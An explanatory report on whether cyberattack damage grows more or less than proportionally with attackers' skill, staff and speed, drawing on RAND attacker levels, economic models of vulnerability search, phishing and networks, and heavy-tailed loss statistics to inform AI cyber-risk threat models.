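# Does cyber damage grow in proportion to attackers' skill, staff and speed?

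## What it means for attack skill to pay off more or less than proportionally

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, spy on, disrupt or extort money through someone else's computer systems. Attackers range from a hobbyist with a free weekend to a state agency that puts a thousand specialists on one target for years. The agency can clearly do more harm, but how much more is an open question. Economists would treat it as a question about returns, meaning how much extra damage follows if attackers become more skilled, more numerous or faster and nothing else changes.

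Damage might saturate, with each increase in skill, staff or speed adding less than the one before. A far better attacker would then do only somewhat more damage than present ones, and past losses would remain a fair guide to future losses. Or damage might compound, meaning that each increase adds more than proportional damage, or that one success makes the next easier. Past losses would then be a poor guide, because they come from less capable attackers.

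AI has made this question practical. Developers now test their models for the ability to find software flaws and write attack code, but the scores don't measure financial damage. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research institute GovAI, found few published threat models that connect the two. They define a threat model as a structured account of how a capability could lead to harm, and of how likely and how large that harm might be. (Security engineers usually use the term more narrowly, for the adversaries and attack paths that a particular system faces.) Any such account has to assume, explicitly or not, how harm grows with capability.

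### From choosing a target to causing harm

Suppose a criminal group decides to extort a mid-sized manufacturer. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues attacker behaviour under 15 goals, and an attack like this one involves most of them. The group gathers information about the company and acquires what it needs, such as servers to work from. It might then get in by tricking an employee, logging in with a stolen password, or using a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that weakens security. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit, and writing one takes different skills from finding the flaw. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it usually issues a patch, an update that fixes it, and customers install the patch after some further delay. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

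After getting in, the group usually still has to keep its foothold, gain higher permissions, hide from security tools or disable them, steal more passwords, work out how the network fits together and move from machine to machine towards whatever matters most. It may also copy valuable data out along the way. Finally, it runs the payload, the part of the malicious software that achieves the attacker's goal. This group's payload is ransomware, which locks the victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment.

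Some attacks require much less of this labour. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. Many early worms spread only when someone opened an email attachment, but others spread without any human action. An attacker can also use a worm to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under their control, typically to send spam or flood websites with traffic. Halstead and Righetti coined the term "elite exploit" for code that makes the worst worms possible. An elite exploit spreads without any action by the user, lets the attacker run code remotely with an administrator's privileges or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems.

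Every attack has a bottleneck, the step that limits how many attempts succeed or how large the attack grows, and improving any other step helps little. For worms that destroy data, Halstead and Righetti identify the bottleneck as the development of elite exploits. For ordinary crime, Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, identify it as skilled labour, because although there are many trained attackers, there are far more vulnerable companies. Full automation would remove that bottleneck and could allow attacks at a much greater scale, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These differences are one reason why the same gain in skill can seem to matter enormously in one kind of attack and hardly at all in another.

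### Inputs, outputs and whose loss counts

Skill, staff and speed are separate inputs, though attackers who have one tend to have the others. Skill determines what an attacker can do, such as finding a zero-day in well-guarded software. Staff determines how much the attacker can do at once. Speed matters mostly relative to the defenders' speed, because an exploit is far more useful if it is ready before the victim has patched than if it is ready a month later.

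On the other side of the ledger are the number of attacks, the share of them that succeed, the damage each success does, and the size of the worst attack that anyone could carry out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their risk models on nearly this split. They estimate yearly damage by multiplying four things:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

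Murray and colleagues then ask how AI changes each factor. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success or in expected damage that comes from using AI. They distinguish "efficacy uplift" (more attempts succeed), "volume uplift" (attackers can launch more attempts) and "target uplift" (attackers can go after larger, more valuable and better defended victims). Their models treat an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, so a gain at one step can be lost at the next.

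That product has no factor for the worst possible attack. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a small fraction of attacks accounts for a disproportionate share of the harm. An improvement that makes the worst possible attack more damaging could therefore matter more than one that doubles the number of routine break-ins, even if it leaves the typical attack unchanged.

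Damage here means the total economic loss to victims and others, which is usually much larger than the attacker's gain. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) compared criminals' revenue with the direct losses of victims, the indirect losses of society and the cost of defence. In 2010 one botnet sent about a third of the world's spam. Its owners made roughly $2.7 million from it, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on preventing spam. Even if the botnet was responsible for only a third of that spending, society spent over $120 for every dollar the owners made.

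The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover was similar. It cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. Nearly all of the loss was lost manufacturing output at the company and its suppliers. The estimate has a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and excludes any ransom, according to ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack…*. It would therefore be the same even if the attacker had gained nothing.

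Criminals decide whether to attack based on how much money they expect to make, so their expected takings govern how many attacks happen. The damage from an attack depends on what other people relied on the victim's computers to do. As attackers become more skilled, their ransom income can therefore level off while the damage keeps rising, or the other way round.

### Elasticity

"More or less than proportional" becomes a number with the help of elasticity, the percentage change in damage that goes with a one per cent change in an input. For larger changes the calculation uses logarithms:

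elasticity = change in log damage ÷ change in log input

If a tenfold increase in some input doubles damage, the elasticity is log 2 ÷ log 10, or about 0.3. If it increases damage tenfold, the elasticity is 1, which means damage grows in exact proportion to the input. If it increases damage a hundredfold, the elasticity is 2.

Elasticity makes a large difference to how much more input an attacker needs to cause far more damage. Halstead and Righetti mention two thresholds for catastrophic harm from AI. California's law SB 53 uses $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. An attacker who can just manage the smaller figure needs ten times the input to reach the larger one if the elasticity is 2, and a hundred times if it is 1. If it is 0.3, the attacker needs more than four million times the input, so in practice skill, staff or speed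 alone will never be enough.

Elasticities also add up when total damage is the product of several factors. Suppose ten times the skill doubles the number of attacks, doubles the share that succeed and multiplies the damage per success by 2.5. Each effect alone is well below proportional, with elasticities of about 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, but together they produce ten times the damage, an elasticity of 1. Someone who measured only the success rate would greatly underestimate how much skill increases damage.

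An elasticity can vary along the curve. If one hard step is the bottleneck, extra skill may add almost nothing until the attacker can manage that step, add a great deal just past that point, and add little again beyond that. An estimate from hobbyists may therefore be useless for states. The elasticity also depends on how skill is measured. Staff can be counted in people and speed measured in hours, but skill has no natural unit. "Ten times as skilled" means nothing until someone chooses a measure, such as the money an operation costs or the time a task would take an expert, and different measures give different elasticities.

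### Better attackers or weaker defences

The relationship between attackers' skill and damage can be drawn as a curve, with skill along the bottom, damage up the side and the world's defences held fixed. The steepness of the curve is the return to skill. When attackers improve and defenders don't, the world moves along the curve. When defenders improve, the whole curve drops, because the same skill does less damage. Growing dependence on computers raises the curve, because there is more to break. Historical data combine movement along the curve with shifts of the curve itself, so anyone who estimates returns directly from a time series risks mistaking one for the other.

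Comparing worm attacks from different periods greatly understates how much skill matters at any one time. From 1998 to 2005, as Halstead and Righetti recount, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. The more recent major worm attacks have come from states and infected roughly as many machines, which makes skill seem to matter very little. But security had improved a great deal by then, so infecting that many machines took much more skill. A lone hacker with the skills of 2003 would achieve almost nothing today.

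Cleaner evidence comes from cases where attackers suddenly improved before defences could change much. In April 2017, for example, a group leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and two major worm attacks used them within two months. Halstead and Righetti call this an unusual natural experiment.

Forecasts depend on which movement will dominate. Murphy and Stone argue that defences in a large part of the economy will not change much, at least until after the damage is done. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Large technology companies may well match better attackers with better defences, but a firm with no set schedule for patching is close to the fixed defender in the textbook graph. Forecasts for such firms depend on the slope of the present curve.

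### A scale for attackers

The research organisation RAND produced the most widely used scale for attackers. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, sorts operations into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. RAND developed the levels to work out what it would take to protect the learned parameters of AI models from theft, but researchers have since used them for cyber risk in general. The last column below gives Halstead and Righetti's rough estimates, based on a small survey, of how many actors can reach each level and no higher.

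| Level | People | Time | Budget per operation | Typical examples | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies | 100–1,000 |
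| OC4 | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 5 |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior employee, who have few resources but start with access. The levels are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes everything below it. They describe operations rather than attackers, so a state capable of OC5 can also run lower-level operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

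The budget grows a millionfold from an amateur's operation (OC1) to a state's (OC5). If damage followed budget with an elasticity of 0.3, an OC5 operation would do about 63 times the damage of an OC1 operation. With an elasticity of 1, it would do a million times as much. With an elasticity of 2, it would do a trillion times as much, so if the OC1 operation did $1,000 of damage, the OC5 operation would do more than the world produces in a year. The elasticity therefore cannot be 2 across the whole scale, though it could be over part of it.

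The scale has a serious defect for this question because skill, staff, time, money, infrastructure and legal cover all rise together, so a difference in damage between OC3 and OC5 cannot be attributed to any one of them. Budget is also an unreliable measure of input for the most capable attackers. States build tools and access over years and reuse them many times, and RAND notes that one more attack costs much less than developing the capability from scratch. Dividing damage by the budget of a single operation would therefore overstate these attackers' returns.

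RAND's experts did estimate one of the four outputs, the success rate. They assumed a fixed defender, an average technology company with only ordinary security, so their scores show movement along the curve, though only by expert judgement. For tricking employees, the chance of success starts at 40 to 60 per cent for amateurs and passes 80 per cent by OC3. For finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, it starts at 20 per cent or less and passes 80 per cent at OC4. Over 80 per cent is the highest score on the scale, and a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent anyway, so the success rate against a given target has to level off somewhere. Where it does so depends on the method, and for a ready supply of zero-days the score is still rising between OC4 and OC5.

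A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion for simple methods. It drew on expert opinion about the theft of AI companies' know-how and found several routes that even OC1 attackers could use, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Those routes work mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side, so extra skill adds little. A success rate near its ceiling doesn't determine how many targets an attacker can take on, how well defended they are, or how far the damage spreads from each. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for the most capable attackers.

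## What economic models predict about extra attack effort

RAND's scores rest on expert judgement. Economists and computer scientists have instead modelled parts of an attack, such as finding flaws, choosing victims or getting paid, to work out what extra effort should yield. Their answers differ mostly because they model different parts. Extra effort tends to bring falling returns when attackers search for flaws or choose victims, but it can bring rising returns, at least for a while, in long attacks and on connected networks.

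### Searching for flaws

Much of the search for vulnerabilities is automated. In fuzzing, a program feeds generated inputs to a piece of software until something crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how adding machines affects this search, using over four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines. But each additional bug found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed, perhaps by two.

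Each new bug tends to take more searching to find because some bugs are much rarer than others. One input in a thousand might trigger an easy bug, and one in a billion a hard one, so searchers find the easy bugs first. If there are about as many one-in-ten-million bugs as one-in-a-million bugs, and the same pattern holds for rarer bugs, each tenfold increase in inputs reveals roughly the same number of new ones. If a searcher with ten bugs must double the machines to find an eleventh, the elasticity of bugs found with respect to machines is about 0.14. If the searcher has 20 bugs and must double the machines to find the next one, it is about 0.07.

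Böhme and Falk give an example in which Google fuzzes its software on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes everything it finds. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on twice as many machines has at most about a 15 per cent chance of finding an unknown critical bug in a month. With 100 times as many machines, the attacker finds at most five.

The experiment simulated extra machines by speeding up the clock on recorded runs, which assumes that the machines coordinate perfectly. The researchers thought this assumption overstated the searcher's performance, but *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines can speed up a search more than proportionally, so the rules are not exact. A bigger limitation is that both rules describe the return from running more of the same fuzzer, not what a better searcher would achieve.

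Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, use a formula that separates the two:

discoveries per week = C × t^(−α)

Here t is the time spent searching, C is roughly the initial rate of discovery, and α measures how quickly that rate falls. If α is above 1, the total number of discoveries approaches a ceiling. If α is exactly 1, the total grows with the logarithm of effort, which is Böhme and Falk's rule. If α is below 1, the total keeps growing, with a long-run elasticity of 1 − α.

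Lohn and Jackson take their values of α from earlier studies. For simple fuzzers it is between 2 and 4, so they saturate. For participants in bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, it is about 0.4. These human searchers therefore have an elasticity of 0.6 and find about four times as many flaws with ten times the effort. Lohn and Jackson also imagine an AI system with an α of 0.04, which would find about nine times as many with the same increase. Extra machines or time therefore help a skilled, creative searcher much more than a crude one.

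Adding people may work better than adding hours. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) compared bug bounty programmes and found that the number of bugs grew with the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so ten times as many researchers found nearly 13 times as many bugs. Each researcher found a limited number, but newcomers kept finding more. Some of this growth could be due to researchers choosing software with plenty of bugs. The supply of bugs also isn't fixed, because programmers keep writing new code. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found that projects fuzzed continuously for years often had bursts of discoveries separated by quiet periods.

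### When defenders search too

Finding a vulnerability is only useful for a zero-day attack if the defender hasn't found it as well. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a simple model of this. Suppose a system contains N undiscovered vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, independently of each other. Each of the attacker's finds then has a D/N chance of being one that the defender has also found, and those no longer count as zero-days. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

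zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)

If a system has ten vulnerabilities and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect to hold 0.9 zero-days, because the two are unlikely to have found the same one. If each finds five, the attacker can expect to hold 2.5. That falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. As both sides find more vulnerabilities, the attacker therefore benefits at first and the defender later.

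But the formula gives a different answer when only the attacker improves. If the defender stays at five finds, the attacker's zero-days grow in exact proportion to its own finds (an elasticity of 1) until it has found all ten and holds five zero-days. The decline in the two-sided version comes entirely from the defender's progress, so it reflects a shift of the damage curve, not its shape. The model therefore supports the view that better attackers will eventually do less harm only if defenders keep pace.

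Garfinkel and Dafoe make the strong assumptions that no new vulnerabilities appear and that the number each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left. They report that the result still holds if searching has diminishing returns, and that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might with similar automated tools. To win in the long run, defenders would have to find most vulnerabilities faster than programmers create new ones.

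The pattern also depends on a flaw becoming harmless once the defender finds it. That may be nearly true for a company that runs its own software and can fix it overnight, but it is much less true for a mid-sized manufacturer, which stays exposed until it installs the patch. Large technology companies could therefore reach the part of the curve that favours defenders long before everyone else does.

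### Why attackers leave so much unattacked

Criminals don't use most publicly known vulnerabilities. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite earlier findings that attacks on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. They attribute this to exploits taking much more work to develop than to keep using.

In one economic model, a mass attacker, who targets large numbers of ordinary computers, pays a large fixed cost for an exploit and then earns less from it as victims patch. A second exploit for the same version of the same software reaches the same machines, so it adds no victims. The attacker therefore waits until the old exploit no longer earns enough, then picks a new one that is easy to develop. Extra skill at writing exploits helps little while the old ones still earn enough.

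Allodi and colleagues tested this on two million attack signatures that the security company Symantec had recorded from more than a million computers. When two attacks hit similar machines, the later one was more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only after a gap of about 800 days. Even after 1,000 days, about 20 per cent of pairs still relied on the same exploit. The clearest exception involved two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was largely a rearranged copy of the first and so took almost no effort to make.

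That exception fits the theory, but it is also a reason to be cautious about using the theory for forecasts. If exploits became nearly free, attackers would lose their reason to wait, and Allodi and colleagues note that their model would then allow the all-powerful attacker of traditional security theory. Their data are from 2013 or earlier, when exploits were expensive. They also say that a shortage of people able to write exploits might produce the same pattern, although they think the competitive underground market makes this unlikely.

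The need to choose profitable victims also limits attackers. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, notes that two billion internet users would outnumber even two million attackers by a thousand to one. Most people therefore never face a determined attacker, however weak their passwords. To profit, a criminal needs the average gain from an attack, counting failures, to exceed its average cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may occasionally give a criminal access to a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

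Attackers have difficulty telling in advance which targets will be profitable. Suppose one person in 10,000 would fall for an attack and has money the attacker can extract, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. According to Herley, the attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among those people as among everyone else. A positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Because such a strong sign is hard to find, most people who would be profitable victims escape.

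Cheaper attacks loosen this constraint. If each attempt cost a tenth as much, the attacker could break even on one success in 200, and the sign would only have to be 50 times as common. Better attack tools may therefore matter more for the many potential victims criminals now ignore than for those they already target. Lohn and Jackson expect a similar effect from automated phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files), because low-profile organisations could start to receive messages tailored to them.

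Skill at breaking in also doesn't help with the last step, turning access into money. In Herley's account, stealing bank passwords is easy, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on in a form the bank can't reverse. Each mule lasts only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits how much thieves can steal. Ransomware avoids much of this problem because the victim pays the attacker directly.

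Criminals also reduce each other's earnings. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compare phishing to fishing in open waters. Money that one phisher steals is no longer available to the others, and victims become more careful with what they have left. The total take therefore rises with total effort, reaches a peak and then falls. Newcomers keep arriving until phishing pays no better than their other options.

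This implies that better tools can reduce phishers' total take. Suppose the total take is E × (10 − E), where E is total effort, so that the average take per unit of effort is 10 − E. If a unit of effort costs 4, people join until E is 6 and the total take is 24. If new tools halve the cost to 2, effort rises by a third to 8 and the total take falls by a third to 16.

The prediction holds only if phishing is past its peak. If effort had cost 7 at the start, cheaper tools would at first have increased takings. Herley and Florêncio's evidence that phishing was past its peak was mostly indirect, such as a 2007 remark by PayPal's security chief that phishing was not among the company's top five loss threats. The model also covers only takings, and damage could rise while takings fall, because a third more phishing means more filtering, cleanup and wasted time. Anderson and colleagues found a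 similar gap between takings and damage for spam.

### Making one step free

An attack consists of many steps, and better technology may improve only one of them. Suppose writing convincing messages takes 60 per cent of a criminal group's working time, and a new tool makes it free. The other 40 per cent of the work remains, so with the same staff the group can carry out at most

1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as many attacks

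Even a perfect tool can't exceed that figure, and one that makes the writing ten times as fast achieves most of that gain, at about 2.2 times. If the group was short of something other than labour, such as victims worth attacking, the gain could be close to zero.

But by the same arithmetic, returns rise once tools start to cover the other steps. If a second tool saves another 30 per cent of the original work, only 10 per cent is left and the group can carry out ten times as many attacks as at the start. The second tool saves half as much labour as the first but multiplies output by 4, compared with 2.5 for the first. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* therefore expects the largest effect when several new capabilities together cover all the steps that limit an attack.

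The Institute also describes several reactions that can hold back an attacker who has the labour to do more. Each extra attempt is another chance for someone to notice, and a zero-day usually stops working soon after defenders notice it. Attackers also risk retaliation. One ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital, and governments may hesitate to attack because they are vulnerable themselves. After a wave of attacks, software makers take security more seriously and victims train their staff. Attackers also run out of easy targets. An expert on the Institute's panel described ransomware groups rushing to use a cheap new exploit, then going quiet after a couple of weeks because they had "used up" the vulnerable victims.

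Lohn and Jackson model a phishing campaign against one organisation in which each message has a 3 per cent chance of fooling its recipient and about a 2.5 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, who then find all the other messages. Sending more messages raises the chance that someone falls for one but also the chance that someone reports one, so beyond a certain point extra messages make the attacker worse off. The chance of getting in unnoticed is about 20 per cent with ten messages, peaks at 28 per cent with 26 messages and falls to 8 per cent with 100.

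In the model, skill has a very different effect from volume. If the messages are good enough to fool 30 per cent of recipients and only 0.5 per cent report them, nine messages give an 84 per cent chance of getting in unnoticed. Detection software that catches a quarter of the messages brings this back down to 28 per cent, so a good defence can cancel the gain from better messages. An attacker can get round the limit on volume by sending a few messages to each of many organisations, provided those organisations don't warn each other.

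### Making every step more reliable

Improving all the steps at once has a much larger effect. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and the attacker has the same chance of success at each. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the chance of success at one step raised to the tenth power.

Whether the returns count as rising or falling depends on how skill is measured. The last column below uses one reasonable measure, in which an attacker is twice as skilled if it fails half as often at each step.

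| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack | Elasticity of overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

If an attacker succeeds 80 per cent of the time at each step of a ten-step attack, halving the failure rate to 10 per cent more than triples the number of attacks that succeed. Once each step works 95 per cent of the time, cutting the failure rate by four fifths, to 1 per cent, increases successful attacks by only about half. Returns to skill therefore go from more than proportional to less than proportional as the attacker improves, even though the attack and the defences stay the same. The switch comes at about 91 per cent success per step. In a 30-step attack it comes at about 97 per cent, so longer attacks have more than proportional returns up to a higher level of skill.

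This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the attack, but attackers can often try again. With one unnoticed retry at each step, the attacker who succeeds 80 per cent of the time at each step would complete 66 per cent of its attacks instead of 11 per cent, and would gain much less from more skill. The steep part of the curve therefore matters most where a failed attempt alerts the defender.

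Total damage can keep growing after an attacker's success rate levels off at 100 per cent, because the number of victims, their size and the spread from each follow separate curves. As the attacker improves, damage could rise steeply several times with flat stretches in between, so a plateau in one measure of success is weak evidence of a plateau in damage.

### Connected systems, shared software and reinvested gains

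One break-in can also open the way to others. *Strategic Cyberwarfare* (Lillethun and Sharma, 2024) models two countries that decide at the same time how much to spend on attacking or defending each entry point to a group of linked systems. Whichever side spends more on an entry point wins it, and neither gets its money back. An attacker who gets into one system can enter all the linked ones at no extra cost. Linking more systems therefore raises the value of a break-in without raising its cost. The defender also has to guard every entry point, because the attacker needs only one.

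The effect of better attackers depends on which side has more at stake, after adjusting for its costs and the number of entry points. If the defender does, as Lillethun and Sharma think likely for critical infrastructure, their formulas imply that halving the attacker's costs doubles the defender's expected total loss, including its spending on defence. This proportional relationship, an elasticity of exactly 1, holds until the two sides' adjusted stakes are equal. At that point the defender's total loss equals the full value of what it could lose, and further cuts in the attacker's costs don't increase it. They lead the defender to spend less on defence and suffer more break-ins.

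Lillethun and Sharma also consider attackers who can reach a whole network but may choose to attack only part of it. Each system they attack adds to the risk of discovery, and discovery ends their access to every linked system. A spy who wants to stay for years may attack only a few systems, while someone who wants quick gains attacks everything. As the network grows, the spy keeps attacking the same number of systems until the network reaches a certain size. Beyond that size, the quick gains outweigh the lasting ones and the spy attacks the whole network. A small change in circumstances can therefore cause a very large change in damage, even when the attacker's skill stays the same.

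Widely used software has a similar effect. Writing an exploit for a popular program takes the same effort whether the attacker uses it on a hundred machines or a million, and attacks that spread by themselves take little more effort to reach twice as many people. An attacker who falls just short of writing the exploit gets nothing, but with slightly more skill may reach every unpatched copy, which is why Halstead and Righetti treat elite exploits as the bottleneck for destructive worms. Extra effort therefore has enormous returns around the point where the exploit starts to work, and small returns below and above it.

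Baksy and Caratelli (2026) model the effect of cyberattacks on a whole economy in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*. In their model, firms hire security staff, attackers choose which size of firm to target, and successful attacks also lower the productivity of firms that were never attacked. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as the attack gets stronger relative to the defence. It rises slowly while the defence is far stronger, fastest when the two are about equal, and slowly again once the attack is far stronger.

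In the model, cyber risk at its present level reduces economic output by about 1.76 per cent. Doubling "attack capacity", the greatest force an attacker can bring against one firm, reduces output by a further 0.75 per cent. Doubling the efficiency with which attackers come into contact with firms instead reduces it by almost 2 per cent more. Total damage therefore rises to about 1.4 times its present level when capacity doubles, and roughly doubles when contact efficiency does. The elasticity of damage is about 0.5 for capacity and about 1 for contact efficiency.

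The difference arises because more powerful attackers concentrate on large firms, which are few. Multiplying capacity by five raises the share of firms under attack by only about 13 per cent. Multiplying contact efficiency by five raises it almost eightfold, and the spillovers to other firms grow with it. In this model, being able to reach many ordinary firms would do more economic damage than being able to break into the best-defended ones. But much of that result depends on the spillovers. Baksy and Caratelli set the strength of the spillovers so that total losses are about four times direct losses, a ratio taken from a study of a single attack, the NotPetya worm of 2017.

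Finally, attackers can spend their gains on further attacks. If a group earns $3 for every $1 it spends and puts half of its earnings into the next round, its budget grows by half each round and is about 58 times as large after ten rounds. If better skills raise its earnings to $4 per dollar spent, the budget doubles each round and is 1,024 times as large after ten. Earning a third more per dollar therefore makes the final budget about 18 times as large. The number of hijacked computers can compound in the same way if the attacker uses them to hijack more.

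A group can't keep reinvesting excess profit for long if other criminals notice the opportunity. In Herley and Florêncio's model, newcomers arrive until there is no excess profit left to reinvest, and Baksy and Caratelli likewise assume that attackers enter freely until attacking is no longer profitable. Reinvestment is more plausible for a group with skills that others can't easily copy. Even then, its income stops compounding when it runs short of victims, money mules or trusted partners.

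### What theory leaves open

Most of these results depend on numbers that theory doesn't supply. The ten-step attack has an elasticity of 2.5 or 0.1 depending on how reliable the attacker already is. Lohn and Jackson's formula gives a ceiling if α is above 1 and endless growth if it is below 1, and the values they use come from studies of simple fuzzers and groups of people, not of the AI systems that now search for flaws. The size of the pool of flaws is uncertain too. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* accepts that the number of security bugs is finite but says "we're nowhere near the saturation point". AISLE is a security company with a commercial interest in that view, though Lohn and Jackson also saw no sign in 2022 that human searchers were running out of flaws to find.

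Theory also can't determine how quickly the restraining reactions arrive. Several of the models compare one settled state with another, reached after newcomers have joined and firms have adjusted their defences, and that transition could take years. Golden Gate Institute notes that defenders have to test updates and new security tools before relying on them, whereas attackers can try something, see whether it works and move on. Attackers who improve rapidly could therefore do a great deal of damage before conditions settle into an equilibrium that looks reassuring in theory.

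Most of the models predict zero-days found, break-ins achieved or money stolen, not damage. Baksy and Caratelli do predict economic losses, but they assume that every successful attack costs the victim the same 27.5 per cent of its output for as long as the attack lasts. Estimating how often an attack does a hundred or a thousand times the usual damage requires records of actual losses.

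## What loss records show about the size of cyber damage

Most recorded cyber losses are small and a few are enormous. The figures come mainly from insurance claims and from commercial databases of public reports, such as company filings, lawsuits and breach notices. Both sources show this gap between ordinary and extreme losses, but neither measures the attacker's skill.

### Ordinary losses and extreme ones

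Several of the main studies use the same database of public reports, Advisen (now owned by Zywave), so they are not independent checks on each other. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) examined 132,126 Advisen events from 2008 to 2020. Only 4,667 (3.5 per cent) had a known financial loss. For malicious data breaches, the average loss was $22 million but the median was $500,000.

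Shevchenko and colleagues found no distinct pattern linking the number of records affected to the size of the loss, so an attacker who can steal ten times as many records won't necessarily do ten times as much damage. The finding also matters for interpreting early research, because researchers often had no financial figures and counted stolen records instead. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette did this in one of the first statistical studies of real cyber incidents, published in 2010.

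Insurance claims are just as uneven. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers almost 70,000 American claims for incidents from 2019 to 2025, about 38,000 of them with recorded losses. Half of those losses were above $83,000, a tenth were above $920,000, and one in 40 was above $5 million. At another insurer, Resilience, ransomware made up less than 6 per cent of the incidents behind claims in the first half of 2026 but caused about three quarters of the losses, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

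Statisticians say that such losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few events account for much of the total. They often describe the largest losses with a power law:

share of losses larger than x = C ÷ x^k

Here C is a constant and k is the tail exponent. If k is 1, losses above $1 billion are a tenth as common as losses above $100 million. If k is 0.7, they are a fifth as common, and if it is 1.5, about a thirtieth. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. When k is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite in theory. In practice, the average of the recorded losses never stabilizes, because eventually a new loss is large enough to raise it again.

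Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated these exponents from Advisen and from SAS, a database of business losses above $100,000. For malicious incidents they got 0.90 in Advisen (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.17) and 0.97 in SAS (0.64 to 1.29). They conclude that cyber losses have an infinite average in most cases, but these estimates use only the 87 largest losses in Advisen and the 67 largest in SAS, and the true exponents could be above or below 1.

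### What ten times as many attacks would do

Whether the exponent is above or below 1 determines how total damage responds to the number of attacks. Suppose that the damage from each attack follows the same power law. Among n attacks, the largest loss will typically be about the size that one attack in n exceeds. Solving the formula above for that size gives

largest loss = a constant × n^(1/k)

With an exponent of 0.7, ten times as many attacks make the largest loss about 27 times as big (10^(1/0.7)). A few of the largest losses make up most of the total, so the total also grows about 27-fold. With an exponent of 1.5, the average loss is finite, so the total grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and the largest loss becomes only about 4.6 times as big.

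| Tail exponent | Largest loss with ten times the attacks | Total loss with ten times the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 (low end of the Advisen interval) | 39 times | 39 times |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 27 times |
| 0.90 (Advisen estimate) | 13 times | 13 times |
| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 10 times |

With an exponent of 0.7, total damage therefore grows by about 1.4% for each 1% increase in the number of attacks. This happens even if attackers become no more skilled and no attack makes the next one easier, because each extra attack is another chance of a catastrophe. The calculation assumes that the extra attacks hit the same mix of targets as the earlier ones. If attackers have already used up the most vulnerable or valuable targets, total damage will grow more slowly.

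This growth must end eventually, because there is a limit to how much one attack can destroy. Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million, the exponent is 0.7, and no single attack can cost more than $10 billion. After about 630 attacks, the largest loss will typically have reached that ceiling. From then on the average loss is stable, and ten times as many attacks do only ten times the damage. If the ceiling is $1 trillion, the change comes after about 16,000 attacks. With enough attacks, even proportional growth must stop, because new attacks increasingly hit businesses that earlier ones have already shut down.

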